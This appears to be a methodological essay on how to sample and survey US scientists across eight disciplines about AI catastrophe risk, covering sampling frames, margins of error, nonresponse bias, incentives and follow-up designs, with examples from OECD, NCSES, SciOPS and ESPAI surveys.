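The team first decides which people its result will describe. It also sets a date, because scientists change jobs, retire and die. Suppose it chooses everyone doing scientific research in the United States on 1 February 2027, except people whose main work is developing AI methods. It divides them into eight disciplines: biology, chemistry, physics, earth sciences, engineering, psychology, the social sciences, and mathematics and computing.

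One country is enough for a first survey, because some countries would need far more invitations than others. In early 2015 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ran a pilot survey of scientific authors around the world. In Italy, 19% of the invited authors completed it, compared with 8% in the United States and 2% in China (Boselli and Galindo-Rueda, 2016, *Drivers and Implications of Scientific Open Access Publishing*). At 2%, getting 400 answers from chemists in China would take 20,000 invitations. The questionnaire was only in English, which may have put some people off, though authors in Japan completed it at the same rate as those in the United States.

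Which career stages and employers a survey covers depends partly on whom the team can find. Professors are easy to find because universities list them, while doctoral students and company scientists are much harder to find. A team that can reach only professors can still run a useful survey, as long as it describes the results as the views of "professors at US universities" rather than "scientists".

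### Four kinds of list

No complete list of scientists exists, even for one country or one field, according to an appendix on surveying scientists in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). Researchers therefore have to choose among incomplete lists, each of which also includes people outside the target population.

| Sampling frame | Scientists missing from it | People to screen out |
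|---|---|---|
| Bibliographic database | Anyone who has not published recently, including many company scientists | Authors who have since left research |
| University staff lists | Scientists in companies and government, and often doctoral students | Retired professors and people who have moved |
| Society membership lists | Everyone who has not joined | Retired members and members who do no research |
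| US file of doctorates | People trained abroad, people without a doctorate and current doctoral students | Doctorate holders who do no research |

For sampling from a bibliographic database, the National Academies recommend finding all the articles in a field and then sampling from their lead authors. The OECD did something similar with Scopus, a large commercial database, but sampled corresponding authors, the people named on a paper as its contacts. The typical corresponding author was in his late 40s or early 50s, and women were heavily underrepresented, more so than in other statistics on researchers. A list of all authors would include more junior scientists, but their email addresses are harder to find.

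Staff lists include university scientists who have not published recently, and the addresses are usually current. But shortcuts in compiling the lists can leave out whole groups of universities. Generation Lab built its commercial list of scholars from a database of every US college and university, starting with those with the lowest admission rates. If the company stopped before the end of the database, its list is missing scientists at less selective universities.

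Universities can also send the invitations. In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024), local coordinators at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed scientists who worked there. About a third of the 20,085 people invited responded. They only had to react to one statement about the cause of COVID-19, which took about ten seconds, so a longer survey would probably have a lower response rate.

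Scientific societies can quickly provide thousands of names, but scientists choose whether to join. Pew Research Center (2015) surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), and its margin of error of ±1.7 percentage points applies only to the association's US-based scientists. If scientists who join are more interested than others in how science affects society, they may also have thought more about AI. Members also don't always respond. In 2025 Sigma Xi, an honour society for researchers, gave the James G. Martin Center contact details for 1,432 members, and 169 (12%) responded, which was often too few to compare groups of scientists.

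The US government's Doctorate Records File covers company scientists best. It lists research doctorates awarded by US institutions since 1920, wherever the holder went on to work. It therefore includes industrial chemists who have never published, but it omits scientists with only foreign doctorates. The federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) uses the file as the frame for its Survey of Doctorate Recipients. An outside team probably could not get the names, because NCSES works under a confidentiality law, but it could ask NCSES to add a question about AI to the survey.

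Without that help, the most practical choice is to use staff lists for university scientists and a bibliographic database for those in companies and government. Company scientists who never publish would still be missing, and the team could not correct for this by weighting because it would have no answers from them.

### Duplicates and dead addresses

A scientist who appears on a list several times is more likely to be chosen. If a team drew papers at random and wrote to their authors, someone with six papers would have about six times the chance of someone with one, and the survey would overrepresent prolific scientists.

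The OECD removed duplicates in two steps. According to an OECD poster, its seven fields contained about 856,000 documents, a total that apparently counts a paper once for each field its journal belonged to. The team picked one of those fields at random for each paper, which left 554,256 papers. It then picked one paper at random for each author, which left 379,218 authors.

Duplicates also arise when a team combines two lists. If it samples 10% of each, a scientist on both has a 19% chance of selection (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), nearly twice that of a scientist on only one. The team can remove duplicates before sampling by matching names and email addresses. Or it can leave them in, check which lists each respondent was on, and give people on both lists a smaller weight.

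About 12% of the OECD's invitations bounced because they were sent in 2015 to addresses printed on papers from 2011. The share was 18% in Germany and 6% in Italy. Boselli and Galindo-Rueda point out that authors who have moved are likely to differ from the rest. If 12% of chemists are unreachable, and 50% of those chemists are concerned about AI compared with 35% of the others, leaving them out lowers the estimated share of concerned chemists by about 1.8 percentage points.

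NCSES does much more to find people. According to its *SDR 2023 OMB Supporting Statement Part B*, staff check postal records and a commercial database about three months before the survey starts. They then search employers' directories, publication databases and social media for anyone still missing, and phone people who may know where that person is. They also check for deaths among continuing sample members over 49. A smaller team could at least look up each sampled scientist's current employer before sending the first email.

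Scientists the team cannot find should stay in the sample and count as nonrespondents, unless the team learns that they have died or left research. Replacing them with people who are easier to find would raise the reported response rate without recovering the missing views. NCSES instead transfers the weight of people whose eligibility it could not establish to people whose eligibility it knows. If a team cannot trace 10 of 100 sampled chemists, each of the other 90 counts as 100 ÷ 90, or about 1.11 people. The weighted total is then correct, but the mix of opinions may still be wrong.

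### How other teams sampled scientists

The sociologist Elaine Howard Ecklund ran a survey that comes close to the design needed here. Between 2005 and 2007, her project randomly sampled professors of biology, chemistry, physics, sociology, economics, psychology and political science at 21 elite US universities (Ecklund and Park, 2009, *Conflict Between Religion and Science Among Academic Scientists?*). Of the 2,198 professors selected, 1,646 (75%) answered a 15-minute questionnaire.

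Ecklund's survey selected 62% of the sociologists at these universities but 29% of the physicists and biologists, because there were far fewer sociologists. It then weighted the answers by discipline. Before any other adjustment, each selected sociologist represented about 1.6 people (1 ÷ 0.62) and each selected physicist about 3.4. Unequal chances of selection cause no bias if the team knows them and weights the answers accordingly, so the National Academies appendix is too strict when it describes a probability sample as one that gives everyone an equal chance of selection.

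Ecklund and Park expected social scientists to be more likely than natural scientists to see an irreconcilable conflict between religion and science, but found no difference. Predictions that psychologists worry more or less about AI than chemists do could also be wrong.

Ecklund's survey covered only professors at elite universities, and its 75% response rate, from nearly 20 years ago, does not indicate what a new survey would get. A later study by Ecklund, Johnson and colleagues, *Religion Among Scientists in International Context*, covered only biology and physics, in eight regions of the world.

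The SciOPS panel at Arizona State University covers more kinds of university scientist, but far fewer of them take part. Its organisers randomly selected research universities and copied names from the websites of departments in six fields (Arroyo-Machado, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI and academic scientists in US universities*). The list had about 18,500 scientists with doctorates, including researchers not on the tenure track, and 1,365 joined, a recruitment rate of 7.5%.

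In September 2023 the organisers invited 777 randomly chosen members to a survey about generative AI, and 232 of them (29.9%) answered. Multiplying this rate by the recruitment rate gives a cumulative response rate of 2.2%, which is the fair figure to compare with ESPAI 2023's 15%. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, field and rank, and found little difference between the respondents and the original list. As with ESPAI, this comparison could easily miss a difference in opinions.

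The SciOPS survey also had too few people in some disciplines. The respondents included 90 geographers and 63 civil and environmental engineers, but only 16 biologists and four public health researchers. The paper labels these counts as weighted, but geographers can hardly make up 39% of the scientists in these fields, so the counts are probably unweighted. With 16 biologists, the margin of error for biology is about ±24 percentage points.

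According to SciOPS, eligible scientists can now also join the panel by filling in a form. Researchers who use the panel for a survey about AI should therefore invite only the members whom the organisers originally sampled, because otherwise the survey will be partly opt-in.

The OECD divided authors by country and field and sampled each group roughly in proportion to its size, inviting at least 30 people from each group where possible. It invited about 61,000 authors, of whom 10% finished the survey and 3% answered part of it. At that rate, 30 invitations yield about three completed surveys, so the minimum ensured that small groups were included but did not guarantee enough responses to analyse them separately. The rate varied by field, from 15% in the arts and humanities to 7% in materials science.

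The OECD has since repeated the survey. *Charting the digital transformation of science* (Bello and Galindo-Rueda, 2020) reports that nearly 12,000 authors responded in 2018. In the 2021 round, over 3,000 people took part by signing in with ORCID, a system of personal identifiers for researchers. The OECD's *Survey of scientific authors* explains that this opened the survey to people who are not corresponding authors. That improves coverage, but if people can join without an individual invitation, nobody knows their chance of selection.

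The Survey of Doctorate Recipients is much larger and has been running since 1973. NCSES's *Survey of Doctorate Recipients (SDR)* reports a 2023 sample of 125,262 people out of about 1.22 million, with a response rate of 65%. Before that round, NCSES dropped 6,684 people who had repeatedly failed to respond. If all of them were still eligible, including them would lower the rate to about 62%, still four times ESPAI's rate.

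NCSES divides the population by 77 fields of study, sex, and whether a person belongs to an underrepresented minority, which makes 308 groups. It requires at least 270 completed questionnaires in each field, for a margin of ±5 points at 90% confidence, or ±6 at the usual 95%. Within each group of new graduates, it sorts the names by age, citizenship, year of doctorate and other details, then selects people at regular intervals down the list. A team surveying chemists could sort them by employer and career stage, then take every tenth name. The shares of doctoral students and company scientists in the sample would then be close to those in the full list.

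### Whether SciOPS has asked about catastrophe

SciOPS has asked scientists about risks from AI, but apparently not about extinction or a similar catastrophe. In the 2023 survey, 78% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about misinformation, 60% about depending too much on AI and 51% about cybersecurity. Half were concerned about human creativity, 44% about privacy and 24% about jobs. A later SciOPS survey covered the effects of US science policy since January 2025.

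The 2023 survey also asked what the federal government should do about generative AI. When the only choices were no federal regulation and a ban on deployment until researchers had studied the consequences, 50% chose the ban. When the organisers added a moderate option, only 8% did. In versions that mentioned possible ethical and unintended consequences, 55% chose the ban without the moderate option and 28% with it. Only 50 to 77 people saw each version, but the drop from 50% to 8% is too large to be chance. Because support for a ban depended so much on the other options, it is weak evidence of how many scientists fear a disaster.

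### How many answers each discipline needs

A survey team can treat each of the eight disciplines as a stratum, a group it samples separately, and decide how many answers it wants from each. A simple random sample of all scientists would leave those numbers to chance and produce few answers from small disciplines.

For a share near 50%, the 95% margin of error from *n* completed answers is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n)

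With 400 answers, this is 4.9 percentage points. The difference between two disciplines has a larger margin, because chance affects both results:

margin of a difference = 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n + 0.25 ÷ n)

With 400 answers from each discipline and shares near 50%, the 95% margin of error is ±4.9 points for one discipline and ±6.9 points for the difference between two. If 50% of sampled biologists and 44% of sampled physicists are concerned, chance could explain the gap. The margins are smaller for shares far from 50%, such as ±2.9 points for a discipline where 10% are concerned. Halving these margins would take 1,600 answers per discipline.

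A survey of this size would often miss real differences. If the true gap between two disciplines is 7 points, the survey has only about a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and the chance reaches 80% only when the gap is about 10 points. Eight disciplines also form 28 pairs, so even if all eight had the same views, one or two pairs would probably appear to differ significantly. The team should therefore decide beforehand which comparisons matter most.

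The number of invitations depends on the response rate. At 40%, the team needs 1,000 invitations per discipline, or 8,000 in total. At 15%, it needs about 2,667 per discipline, or 21,333 in total. At the 2.2% that SciOPS achieved, it would need over 18,000 invitations for one discipline, nearly as many as the names SciOPS had for all six of its fields.

The team should vary the number of invitations by discipline if it expects different response rates. At the 7% rate the OECD got in materials science, 2,667 invitations would bring about 187 responses, and reaching 400 would take about 5,700 invitations. Some disciplines may be too small to yield 400 responses. If only 2,000 people work in a discipline and the response rate is 15%, inviting all of them brings 300 responses. The margin of error is then about ±5.2 points, slightly smaller than usual for 300 responses because the respondents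 make up 15% of the discipline.

All these margins cover only sampling error. Suppose 40% of chemists and 40% of physicists are concerned, but concerned chemists are 1.5 times as likely to answer as unconcerned ones, while concerned and unconcerned physicists are equally likely to answer. The survey would find about 50% concern in chemistry and 40% in physics, and this 10-point difference could be statistically significant even though the disciplines do not differ. If concerned physicists were also 1.5 times as likely to answer, both figures would be 10 points too high, but the survey would correctly show no difference between the disciplines.

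### What equal samples cost the overall figure

Taking 400 answers from every discipline makes the disciplines easier to compare, but it makes the estimate for scientists as a whole less precise. Suppose there are two disciplines, one with 80% of all scientists and the other with 20%. The larger discipline supplies 50% of the answers but should count for 80%, so each of its answers gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. Each answer from the smaller discipline gets a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4.

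Without these weights, the overall figure could be badly wrong. If 30% of the larger discipline and 60% of the smaller one are concerned, the true share is 36%, but the unweighted survey would give 45%. Weighting corrects this, but it also makes the result depend more on the 400 people with large weights. If opinions vary about equally within each discipline, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

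design effect = average of the squared weights ÷ (average weight)²

Here the average weight is 1, so the design effect is (1.6² + 0.4²) ÷ 2 = 1.36. The 800 answers are therefore about as informative as 588 answers (800 ÷ 1.36) from a simple random sample, and the overall margin of error rises from ±3.5 to ±4.0 points.

With eight disciplines, the loss of precision depends on how unequal they are in size. The table assumes that they contain 30%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 5% of scientists, and that the team gets 3,200 answers in total. The third plan follows the same principle as NCSES. It keeps the sample as close to proportional as possible while getting at least 270 answers from every discipline.

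| Plan | Answers from the largest discipline | Answers from each of the three smallest | Margin for the largest | Margin for each of the smallest | Overall margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 400 | 400 | ±4.9 | ±4.9 | ±2.1 |
| Proportional | 960 | 160 | ±3.2 | ±7.7 | ±1.7 |
| Proportional, with at least 270 each | 844 | 270 | ±3.4 | ±6.0 | ±1.8 |

Equal samples have a design effect of 1.44 here, which adds less than half a percentage point to the overall margin of error. That is a small loss of precision for a survey meant mainly to compare disciplines. If the overall figure mattered most, the third plan would be better, because it is almost as precise as the proportional plan and still gives usable results for small disciplines.

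Published margins of error do not always account for the precision lost through weighting. Pew's margin of ±1.7 points for its AAAS survey does, since a simple random sample of the same size would have had a margin of ±1.6. Arroyo-Machado and colleagues report a margin of ±6.4 points for SciOPS, which is what the ordinary formula gives for 232 unweighted answers, so the true margin is larger.

Sampling universities first, as SciOPS did, can also make the overall figure less precise, because colleagues may think alike. If the 3,200 answers came in groups of 20 from 160 universities, and answers within a university had a correlation of just 0.02, the variance of the overall figure would rise by a further 38%. Sampling fewer people from each of more universities makes this increase smaller, but the team must then copy more staff lists.

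### Scientists who work across fields or use machine learning

Each scientist must belong to exactly one stratum before sampling starts, even if she works in two fields. The available lists classify people differently. Staff lists give a department, databases give the fields of the journals in which a person publishes, and the doctorate file gives the subject of a degree that may be 40 years old. The OECD chooses one of a journal's fields at random, which is fair on average but could classify a neuroscientist as a physicist because of one paper. Classifying her by the field of most of her recent papers would make such mistakes rarer.

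The team can correct the remaining mistakes by asking respondents for their main discipline. Suppose it invites 1 in 5 physicists and 1 in 20 biologists, and someone it sampled as a physicist replies that she is a biologist. The team should count her answer in the results for biology but keep her original weight of 5, because she had a 1 in 5 chance of selection. Giving her a biologist's weight of 20 would count her answer at four times the correct weight.

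A survey should classify scientists who use machine learning under their own disciplines. The questionnaire can ask about each person's main work and how often they use machine learning. *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (2025) takes a similar approach, surveying authors from 50 sociology journals, including both computational sociologists and others.

Recording which scientists use machine learning also lets the team check whether users are more or less concerned than non-users. If a quarter of the 400 chemists use it, comparing them with the other 300 gives a margin of about ±11 points, which is too wide to detect small differences. If the share is the same across all eight disciplines, the team could compare 800 users with 2,400 others, and the margin would fall to about ±5 points after allowing for the weights.

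Mathematics and computing will need more invitations than the other disciplines, because the lists will include many people who develop AI methods for a living. If they make up 30% of respondents, the team needs about 3,800 invitations at a 15% response rate to get 400 responses from everyone else. The team could ask the AI developers the same questions and report their answers separately, rather than exclude them. It could then compare AI researchers with other scientists who received the same invitation in the same month, which no existing survey seems to allow.

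## Getting the sampled scientists to answer

Even in a random sample of chemists, those worried about AI may answer more often than the rest. A survey team can try to attract a wider mix of people. It can also vary its invitations and payments at random and compare the groups to see how strongly opinion affects who answers. Few teams run this kind of experiment. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) reviewed papers published in five leading economics journals between 2015 and August 2020. Of the surveys that researchers ran themselves, 52% offered an incentive, but only two papers varied it at random.

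### Varying the stated topic

Suppose the team writes one questionnaire about research funding, gene editing and AI, including the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. It randomly divides its sample into three groups and invites one to a survey about science and technology, one to a survey about AI, and one to a survey about the risks of AI. The groups hold the same opinions on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the invitation must be the cause. The table shows one possible outcome, with invented numbers.

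| Stated topic | Response rate | Share of respondents who are concerned | Concerned replies per 100 invited | Unconcerned replies per 100 invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 18% | 35% | 6.3 | 11.7 |
| AI | 20% | 40% | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Risks of AI | 19% | 50% | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The response rates are almost equal, but the invitation that named the risks brought in 50% more concerned people than the science invitation did, and about 20% fewer unconcerned people. A team that compared only response rates, as Grace did with her logos in 2022, would miss this difference.

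The true ratio of concerned to unconcerned scientists is the same in every group, so it cancels out when the team compares two invitations:

k under invitation A ÷ k under invitation B = (sA ÷ (1 − sA)) ÷ (sB ÷ (1 − sB))

Here *s* is the share of respondents who are concerned. For the risk and science invitations, this gives 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.86. The experiment therefore gives the ratio of *k* between two invitations, but not its value under either. To find those values, the team needs an assumption about *k* under one of the invitations.

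| Assumed k, science invitation | Implied k, AI invitation | Implied k, risk invitation | True share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 1.30 | 43% |
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.86 | 35% |
| 1.5 | 1.86 | 2.79 | 26% |

The science invitation probably has the *k* closest to 1, because it gives people the least reason to decide whether to respond based on their views on AI. Before seeing any answers, the team should state that the main result will come from this invitation.

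If all three groups gave the same answers, *k* would be the same under every invitation, but that shared value could be 1 or 2. A physicist who finds talk of extinction silly may delete every survey about the future of technology, whatever its title, and comparing titles would not reveal his absence. Chance could also hide a small difference between invitations. With 3,200 answers split equally, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 4 percentage points. Even if 40% of respondents in both groups were concerned, *k* could be nearly 1.2 times as high under one invitation as under the other.

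An invitation can also change people's answers without changing who responds. The sponsor had this effect in the gun control experiment by Tourangeau and his colleagues, who could distinguish it from a change in who responded because they already had everyone's earlier answers. A team surveying scientists could run a similar test on the 232 members of the SciOPS panel who answered questions about AI in 2023, but with so few people it would detect only large effects.

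### Adding the sponsor

The team can vary the sponsor in the same experiment. Three topics and two sponsors make six versions of the invitation, and each sponsor appears on half of them. Comparing the sponsors therefore uses all 3,200 answers, 1,600 for each sponsor, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The American National Election Studies (ANES) used the same approach with 40 versions of the questionnaire in a postal follow-up to its 2020 survey of voters, combining five forms of invitation, two titles, two lengths and two choices of content.

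*Experimental Effects of Advance Postcards, Survey Title, Questionnaire Length, and Questionnaire Content* (2022), which seems to describe the same follow-up, reports that the title "National Survey of Households" got a slightly higher response rate than a longer title, and that advance postcards made no difference. These results suggest that small changes to an invitation rarely change the response rate much, but they come from a survey of households, and a response rate is weak evidence about *k*.

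For scientists, the most useful sponsors to compare would be a university department and an organisation known for warning about AI. Both would have to be real partners in the survey, because inventing sponsors, as Tourangeau and his colleagues did, would be hard to justify with scientists who may later read the results.

### How vague an invitation can be

A vague invitation keeps people from deciding whether to take part based on the topic, but they have a right to know what they are agreeing to. Researchers can largely meet both aims by keeping the email vague and explaining the survey before the questions begin.

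The University of Bonn's ethics committee approved ESPAI 2023, whose emails were deliberately vague about the topic. Grace and colleagues also sent an announcement inviting questions and discussed concerns with the researchers who replied. Another committee might require more than this.

The invitation email can reasonably describe the survey in general terms, as long as the description is accurate. Calling it "a survey about science and technology" would mislead people if 19 of its 20 questions were about AI, so a survey described that way needs a substantial share of general questions. Including them makes the questionnaire longer, which probably means fewer answers.

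Everyone who clicks the link should see the same page, whichever email they received. It would name all the sponsors and funders, give the survey's length and the payment, explain who can link names to answers, and state that some questions ask about outcomes as bad as human extinction. People could then continue or leave.

Some will leave because of that last sentence, so the page does not prevent selection by topic. But the team can count them, which it cannot do with people who delete an email. Suppose 500 chemists reach the page, 25 leave and 40% of the other 475 are concerned. The concerned share of all 500 is between 38%, if none of the 25 are concerned, and 43%, if all of them are. The page also gives everyone the same information just before the questions, which should weaken any direct effect of the email on their answers.

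### Evidence on payment

The $50 offer substantially raised the response rate in the ESPAI 2023 pilot, but Grace and her colleagues don't say by how much. The comparison was also short, because the pilot invitations went out only four days before the main ones, and the organisers then offered the money to the unpaid group too. Any comparison of the two groups' answers should use only those that arrived before the organisers extended the offer.

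Grace said that an earlier offer of $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate. This is harder to use as evidence because she did not say whether the team had assigned the offer at random. A large sum from a stranger may look like a scam, but any drop could also be due to chance or to other changes in the emails.

*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) reports the largest experiment on scientists covered here. Myers and Tham emailed 131,672 professors, a random half of those they had found in all major fields at about 150 US institutions. Of these, 4,388 (3.3%) completed the survey. They randomly offered each professor nothing, a lottery for a gift card, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, or both the lottery and the vote. They also randomly assigned each professor zero, one or two reminders. About 1.9% of those with no incentive and no reminder completed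 the survey, compared with 4.5% of those with both incentives and two reminders. The reminders had a much stronger effect than the incentives.

Even the highest of these rates is far below ESPAI's 15%, perhaps because a lottery ticket is worth much less than a guaranteed $50. At a 3.3% response rate, getting 400 answers from each of eight disciplines would take about 96,000 invitations. The source of the addresses also mattered. Myers and Tham took theirs from university websites and report a response rate more than twice that of earlier surveys that used corresponding authors' addresses.

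Randomising the incentives and reminders reduced the number of answers. If everyone had received both incentives and both reminders, a 4.5% response rate would have brought about 5,900 answers instead of 4,388. Myers and Tham accepted the loss because the random variation let them correct for selection. Their method estimates each person's chance of responding and checks whether answers change with it. If they do, the analyst can use the trend to estimate the answers of people who did not respond, though extending it from 4.5% to 100% relies heavily on the assumption that the trend continues.

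Prepaid cash goes to everyone sampled, whether or not they answer. In a postal follow-up to its 2016 survey, ANES enclosed $5 with a one-page questionnaire and later offered $20 to people who had not replied. Of 4,725 cases, 2,026 completed it, a response rate of 45%. The $5 notes alone would have cost about $23,600, or $12 per completed questionnaire. At a 15% response rate, they would cost $33 per completed questionnaire. This evidence also comes from households, and it does not separate the effect of the cash from that of the short questionnaire or the later offer. A team surveying scientists could test prepaid cash by posting it to a random few hundred and emailing the rest.

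### Whom the money brings in

A higher response rate helps only if the extra people make the sample more like the population. Dutz and colleagues could check this in Norway, where the national statistics agency invited 10,000 randomly chosen adults to take a survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown and linked the answers to official records. The online invitations offered different chances of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Of the people offered no chance, 45.7% took part, compared with 51.6% of those offered the highest chances (7% or 10%).

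The larger incentive made the sample less representative. Before the lockdown, unpaid participants had earned about 18% more than the population average, and those offered the highest chances had earned 30% more. The two groups' answers also differed, with 7.5% of the unpaid participants having applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those offered the highest chances. Weighting by age, sex, schooling and immigration status often made the errors larger.

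A team with no official records can still find out what the extra people were like:

share concerned among people brought in by payment = (r₁ × s₁ − r₀ × s₀) ÷ (r₁ − r₀)

Here *r* is the response rate, *s* is the share of respondents who are concerned, and the subscripts mark the paid (1) and unpaid (0) groups. Suppose 15% of unpaid scientists answer and 45% of them are concerned, while 25% of paid scientists answer and 39% are concerned. The payment brought in 10 extra people per 100 invited, of whom 9.75 − 6.75 = 3 were concerned, or 30%. Scientists who needed a payment were much less likely to be concerned than those who answered without one, which would be strong evidence that interest in the topic had inflated the unpaid result.

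The formula assumes that nobody who would answer without payment refuses because money is offered. If Grace is right that $100 put people off, that assumption can fail. The estimate is also imprecise. Its margin of error is ±20 points with 1,000 invitations in each group, about as many as in the ESPAI pilot, and about ±9 points with 5,000.

In Norway, reminders and money changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing active nonparticipants, who saw the invitation and found the incentive too small, from passive ones, who never saw it. Scientists probably include both kinds. A larger payment can persuade a chemist who read the email and thought $50 too little for her time. It won't help with a colleague whose spam filter caught the email, but a letter or phone call could reach him. The team should therefore randomize the number and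 type of contacts as well as the payment.

### Fewer invitations and more money for each

The proposal to invite fewer AI authors and pay them more also makes sense for scientists in general, provided the money changes who answers. Suppose 30% of scientists are concerned about AI risk and the survey team has $160,000 for payments.

| Plan | Response rate | Answers | k | Survey result | Bias | Margin of error |
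|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21,333 invited, $50 each | 15% | 3,200 | 1.5 | 39% | 9 points | ±1.7 |
| 4,000 invited, $100 each, money changes who answers | 40% | 1,600 | 1.2 | 34% | 4 points | ±2.3 |
| 4,000 invited, $100 each, money does not change who answers | 40% | 1,600 | 1.5 | 39% | 9 points | ±2.4 |

If the extra money lowers *k* from 1.5 to 1.2, the smaller survey is clearly better, because the bias falls by much more than the margin of error rises. If *k* stays at 1.5, the team loses half its answers and gains only a higher response rate. The Norwegian survey shows that the bias could also grow. Either way, 1,600 answers leave only 200 per discipline, with a margin of about ±7 points for each.

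A 40% response rate is optimistic, given the results among professors and AI authors. The team could test both payments on a tenth of the sample before deciding. It would be safer to concentrate the extra money on people who did not respond to earlier requests.

### Following up a sample of nonrespondents

In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed drawing a random subsample of the people who did not answer and pursuing them much harder than the survey team could afford to pursue everyone.

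Suppose it invites 8,000 scientists and 2,400 of them (30%) answer, of whom 40% are concerned. It draws 560 of the other 5,600 at random, manages to get an answer from every one of them, and finds that 25% are concerned. The 560 stand for all 5,600, so the estimate for scientists as a whole is

0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 25% = 12% + 17.5% = 29.5%

Each follow-up answer has to count ten times. Adding the 560 answers to the first 2,400 without this weighting would give 37%, because the people who were hardest to persuade to answer would make up only 19% of the data instead of 70%.

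The follow-up also measures *k* directly. In this example, 41% of concerned scientists and 26% of the others answered the first time, so *k* was about 1.6. The follow-up removes a bias of 10.5 points and raises the margin of error only from ±2.0 points for the first wave to ±2.6 for the combined estimate. Within a single discipline, however, the follow-up would include only about 70 people, and the margin would be about ±7 points. Comparing disciplines would require a larger follow-up or the assumption that *k* is the same in all of them.

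NORC, a US research organisation, uses such a follow-up when it recruits its AmeriSpeak panel. It first contacts households by post and phone, then sends a subsample of nonrespondents a FedEx package offering more money and visits them in person. For scientists, the equivalent might be a courier letter, a phone call to the office, $100 and a questionnaire cut to five questions. The wording of the catastrophe question should stay the same, and people reached by phone should enter their answer online, since some may give a different figure to an interviewer. The follow-up should start within weeks, before news about AI has time to change opinions.

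### When the follow-up also has refusals

No team will get answers from all 560. If 60% answer, the remaining 40% represent 28% of all scientists (0.40 × 0.70), and their views are unknown. The true share of scientists who are concerned could be anywhere from 22.5%, if none of those who didn't answer are concerned, to 50.5%, if all of them are. Without the follow-up, the range would have been 12% to 82%, so even an incomplete follow-up removes most of the uncertainty.

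Researchers usually get a single figure by assuming that the holdouts resemble the people who answered the follow-up, which again gives 29.5%. If only 10% of the holdouts are concerned, the true figure is about 25%.

*Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption failed badly in the 2020 ANES follow-up. ANES wrote to 8,000 addresses from its original sample, and 48.3% of the eligible cases responded. Among people who answered the first mailing, 87.9% said they had voted in the presidential election, compared with 81.9% of those who answered only after further mailings. Assuming that everyone else resembled the late responders would have put turnout above 80%, but the official figure was 66.4%. Li and colleagues calculate that only 42.4% of those who never answered had voted.

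Voting is probably an extreme case, because interest in politics makes people more likely both to vote and to answer an election survey. Some respondents may also have falsely said they voted, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, the late responders differed from the early ones by 6 points and from the holdouts by nearly 40.

Li and colleagues assume that the link between voting and responding was equally strong in the first two rounds of contact, and use the change between rounds to estimate turnout among people who never responded. Combined with census data, this method gave estimates very close to the official turnout.

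In a simplified version for scientists, suppose that of 1,000 people invited, 60 concerned and 70 unconcerned answer the first email, and 48 concerned and 63 unconcerned answer the reminder. The concerned share of respondents falls from 46% to 43% because a larger fraction of the concerned people had already answered. If *k* was the same both times, these counts fit only a *k* of 2 and a true concerned share of 30%.

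But if just two of the unconcerned people who answered the reminder had been concerned instead, the estimate would rise from 30% to 39%. Opinions about AI are unlikely to affect response as strongly as voting does, so the method would need a very large survey. The records it requires, including the date of every contact, are still worth keeping. Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024) show in *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* that randomly varying the total number of requests is not enough for such a correction if people's willingness to respond changes over time.

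### What the team should publish

Readers can judge selection only if they know what happened to everyone in the sample. The table gives invented results for two disciplines.

| | Chemists | Physicists |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 2,667 | 2,667 |
| Could not be reached | 213 | 160 |
| Refused in writing | 40 | 35 |
| Left at the consent page | 60 | 45 |
| Never replied | 1,934 | 2,007 |
| Left partway through | 20 | 20 |
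| Completed the survey | 400 | 400 |
| Completed it but declined to give a probability of catastrophe | 80 | 40 |
| Gave a probability of at least 10% | 128 | 126 |
| Share of those who gave a number | 40% | 35% |
| The same share if k is 2/3 | 50% | 45% |
| The same share if k is 1.5 | 31% | 26% |

Among respondents who gave a probability, chemists appear more worried than physicists, by 40% to 35%. But twice as many chemists declined to give one, and as a share of everyone who completed the survey, the figures are 32% and 31.5%. Leaving out the people who declined would suggest a difference between the disciplines that may not exist.

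The team should also publish the same counts for each version of the invitation, along with the full text of every email, letter and consent page. ANES published five sample questionnaires that together show how its 40 versions differed. The team should list the sponsors and funders beside these texts, so readers can see which names each group saw before answering.

The published data should include each respondent's weight, with separate columns for the chance of selection, the follow-up and any demographic adjustment. Combining these components into one number would prevent others from undoing an adjustment they disagree with. NORC already reports response rates, field dates, margins of sampling error and the design effect for its surveys, partly to meet the transparency standards of the pollsters' association AAPOR.

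*Worst Case Resistance Testing* (2023) proposes another useful figure, the number of additional cases that would reverse a result. If 55% of 3,200 respondents are concerned, 320 more unconcerned answers would produce a tie. In a survey with more than 18,000 nonrespondents, fewer than 2% of them could supply those answers.

Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan before the 2023 survey, and a team surveying scientists should register its values of *k* in advance too. Otherwise it could choose the range after seeing the answers and keep only values for which its main finding holds.
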